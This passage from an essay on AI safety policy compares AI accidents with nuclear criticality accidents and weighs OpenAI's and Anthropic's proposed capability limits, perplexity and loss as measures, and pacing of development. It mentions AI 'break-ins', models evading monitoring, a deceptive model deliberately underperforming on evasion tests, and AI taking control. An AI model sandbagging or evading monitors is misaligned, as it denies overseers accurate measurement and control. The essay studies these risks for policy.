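Developers are well placed to find the causes of an AI failure, provided somebody has noticed it. Investigators of the SL-1 accident had a wrecked reactor and no surviving witnesses, whereas developers investigating the 2026 break-ins had detailed records and could run the same model again. Anthropic also trained a model on flawed tasks to see whether these would produce similar behaviour. Repeating an accident under controlled conditions is a great advantage, although it doesn't directly reveal a model's aims.

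The next AI system arrives soon after the last and may not resemble it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, eleven months later. Los Alamos also took eleven months to go from Slotin's accident to its first remote experiment, and that was the fastest of the four main cases. A rule made at that speed could take effect after the model that prompted it was out of date.

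Some lessons would carry over to new models better than others. A rule that staff must monitor every test applies to any model, but a finding that one training method makes models honest might not apply to a more capable model trained differently. The rules drawn from TGN1412 fell short in Rennes for the same reason.

People can still halt the work, as OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did in 2026. But each stopped only its own tests, and a developer that pauses may expect its competitors to continue. After Castle Bravo, neither side in the Cold War wanted to stop nuclear testing alone. If an AI system were able to take control, people could no longer count on being able to stop it.

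Together, these conditions make a survivable AI accident likely, and several such accidents have already happened. The conditions give much less reason to expect that people will notice a well-hidden failure or that its lesson will still apply a year later.

### Limits on the size of each step

One response is to approach dangerous levels of capability in small steps and stop after each one to check the safeguards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

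In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes a warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Those who gave the warning said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a limit that rises whenever developers feel confident could fail to restrain them. But a temporary limit can still be useful. The crews at Pajarito intended to reach criticality, and their rules controlled how fast they approached it and what they had to measure on the way.

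Any such scheme needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If the model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and this falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which also falls as the model improves.

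A limit on computing power, such as the threshold in California's law, misses the gains developers make by getting more from the same amount of computing. A limit on perplexity would account for those gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity for this reason but wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure.

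Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Pachocki wanted each developer to adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three problems with using loss as the limit.

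The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss, much as a reflector brings plutonium closer to criticality without adding any plutonium.

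Kaplan also objects that companies could change their training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. A limit on loss alone could therefore encourage the kind of training that had already gone wrong.

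Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so Kaplan had an interest in which measure was chosen, but his examples are persuasive because they come from OpenAI's own models and the gaps in capability are large. He still wanted developers to track loss, along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what makes a critical try dangerous, but they are harder to measure, and a deceptive model might deliberately do badly on a test of evasion.

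Small steps worked at Los Alamos because the crews could estimate from their 1/M curve how much material they could still add. Developers can't make a similar estimate from these AI measures, because nobody knows what loss or capability score would allow an AI system to take control, or whether any single score would. Small steps would still help, because each model would resemble the one before and developers would be more likely to learn something useful from its accidents. But they could build a model capable of taking control without recognising that they had.

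The time between steps also matters. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Two weeks would have been long enough for AISI and OpenAI to discover their 2026 break-ins, but Anthropic needed months to find its own.
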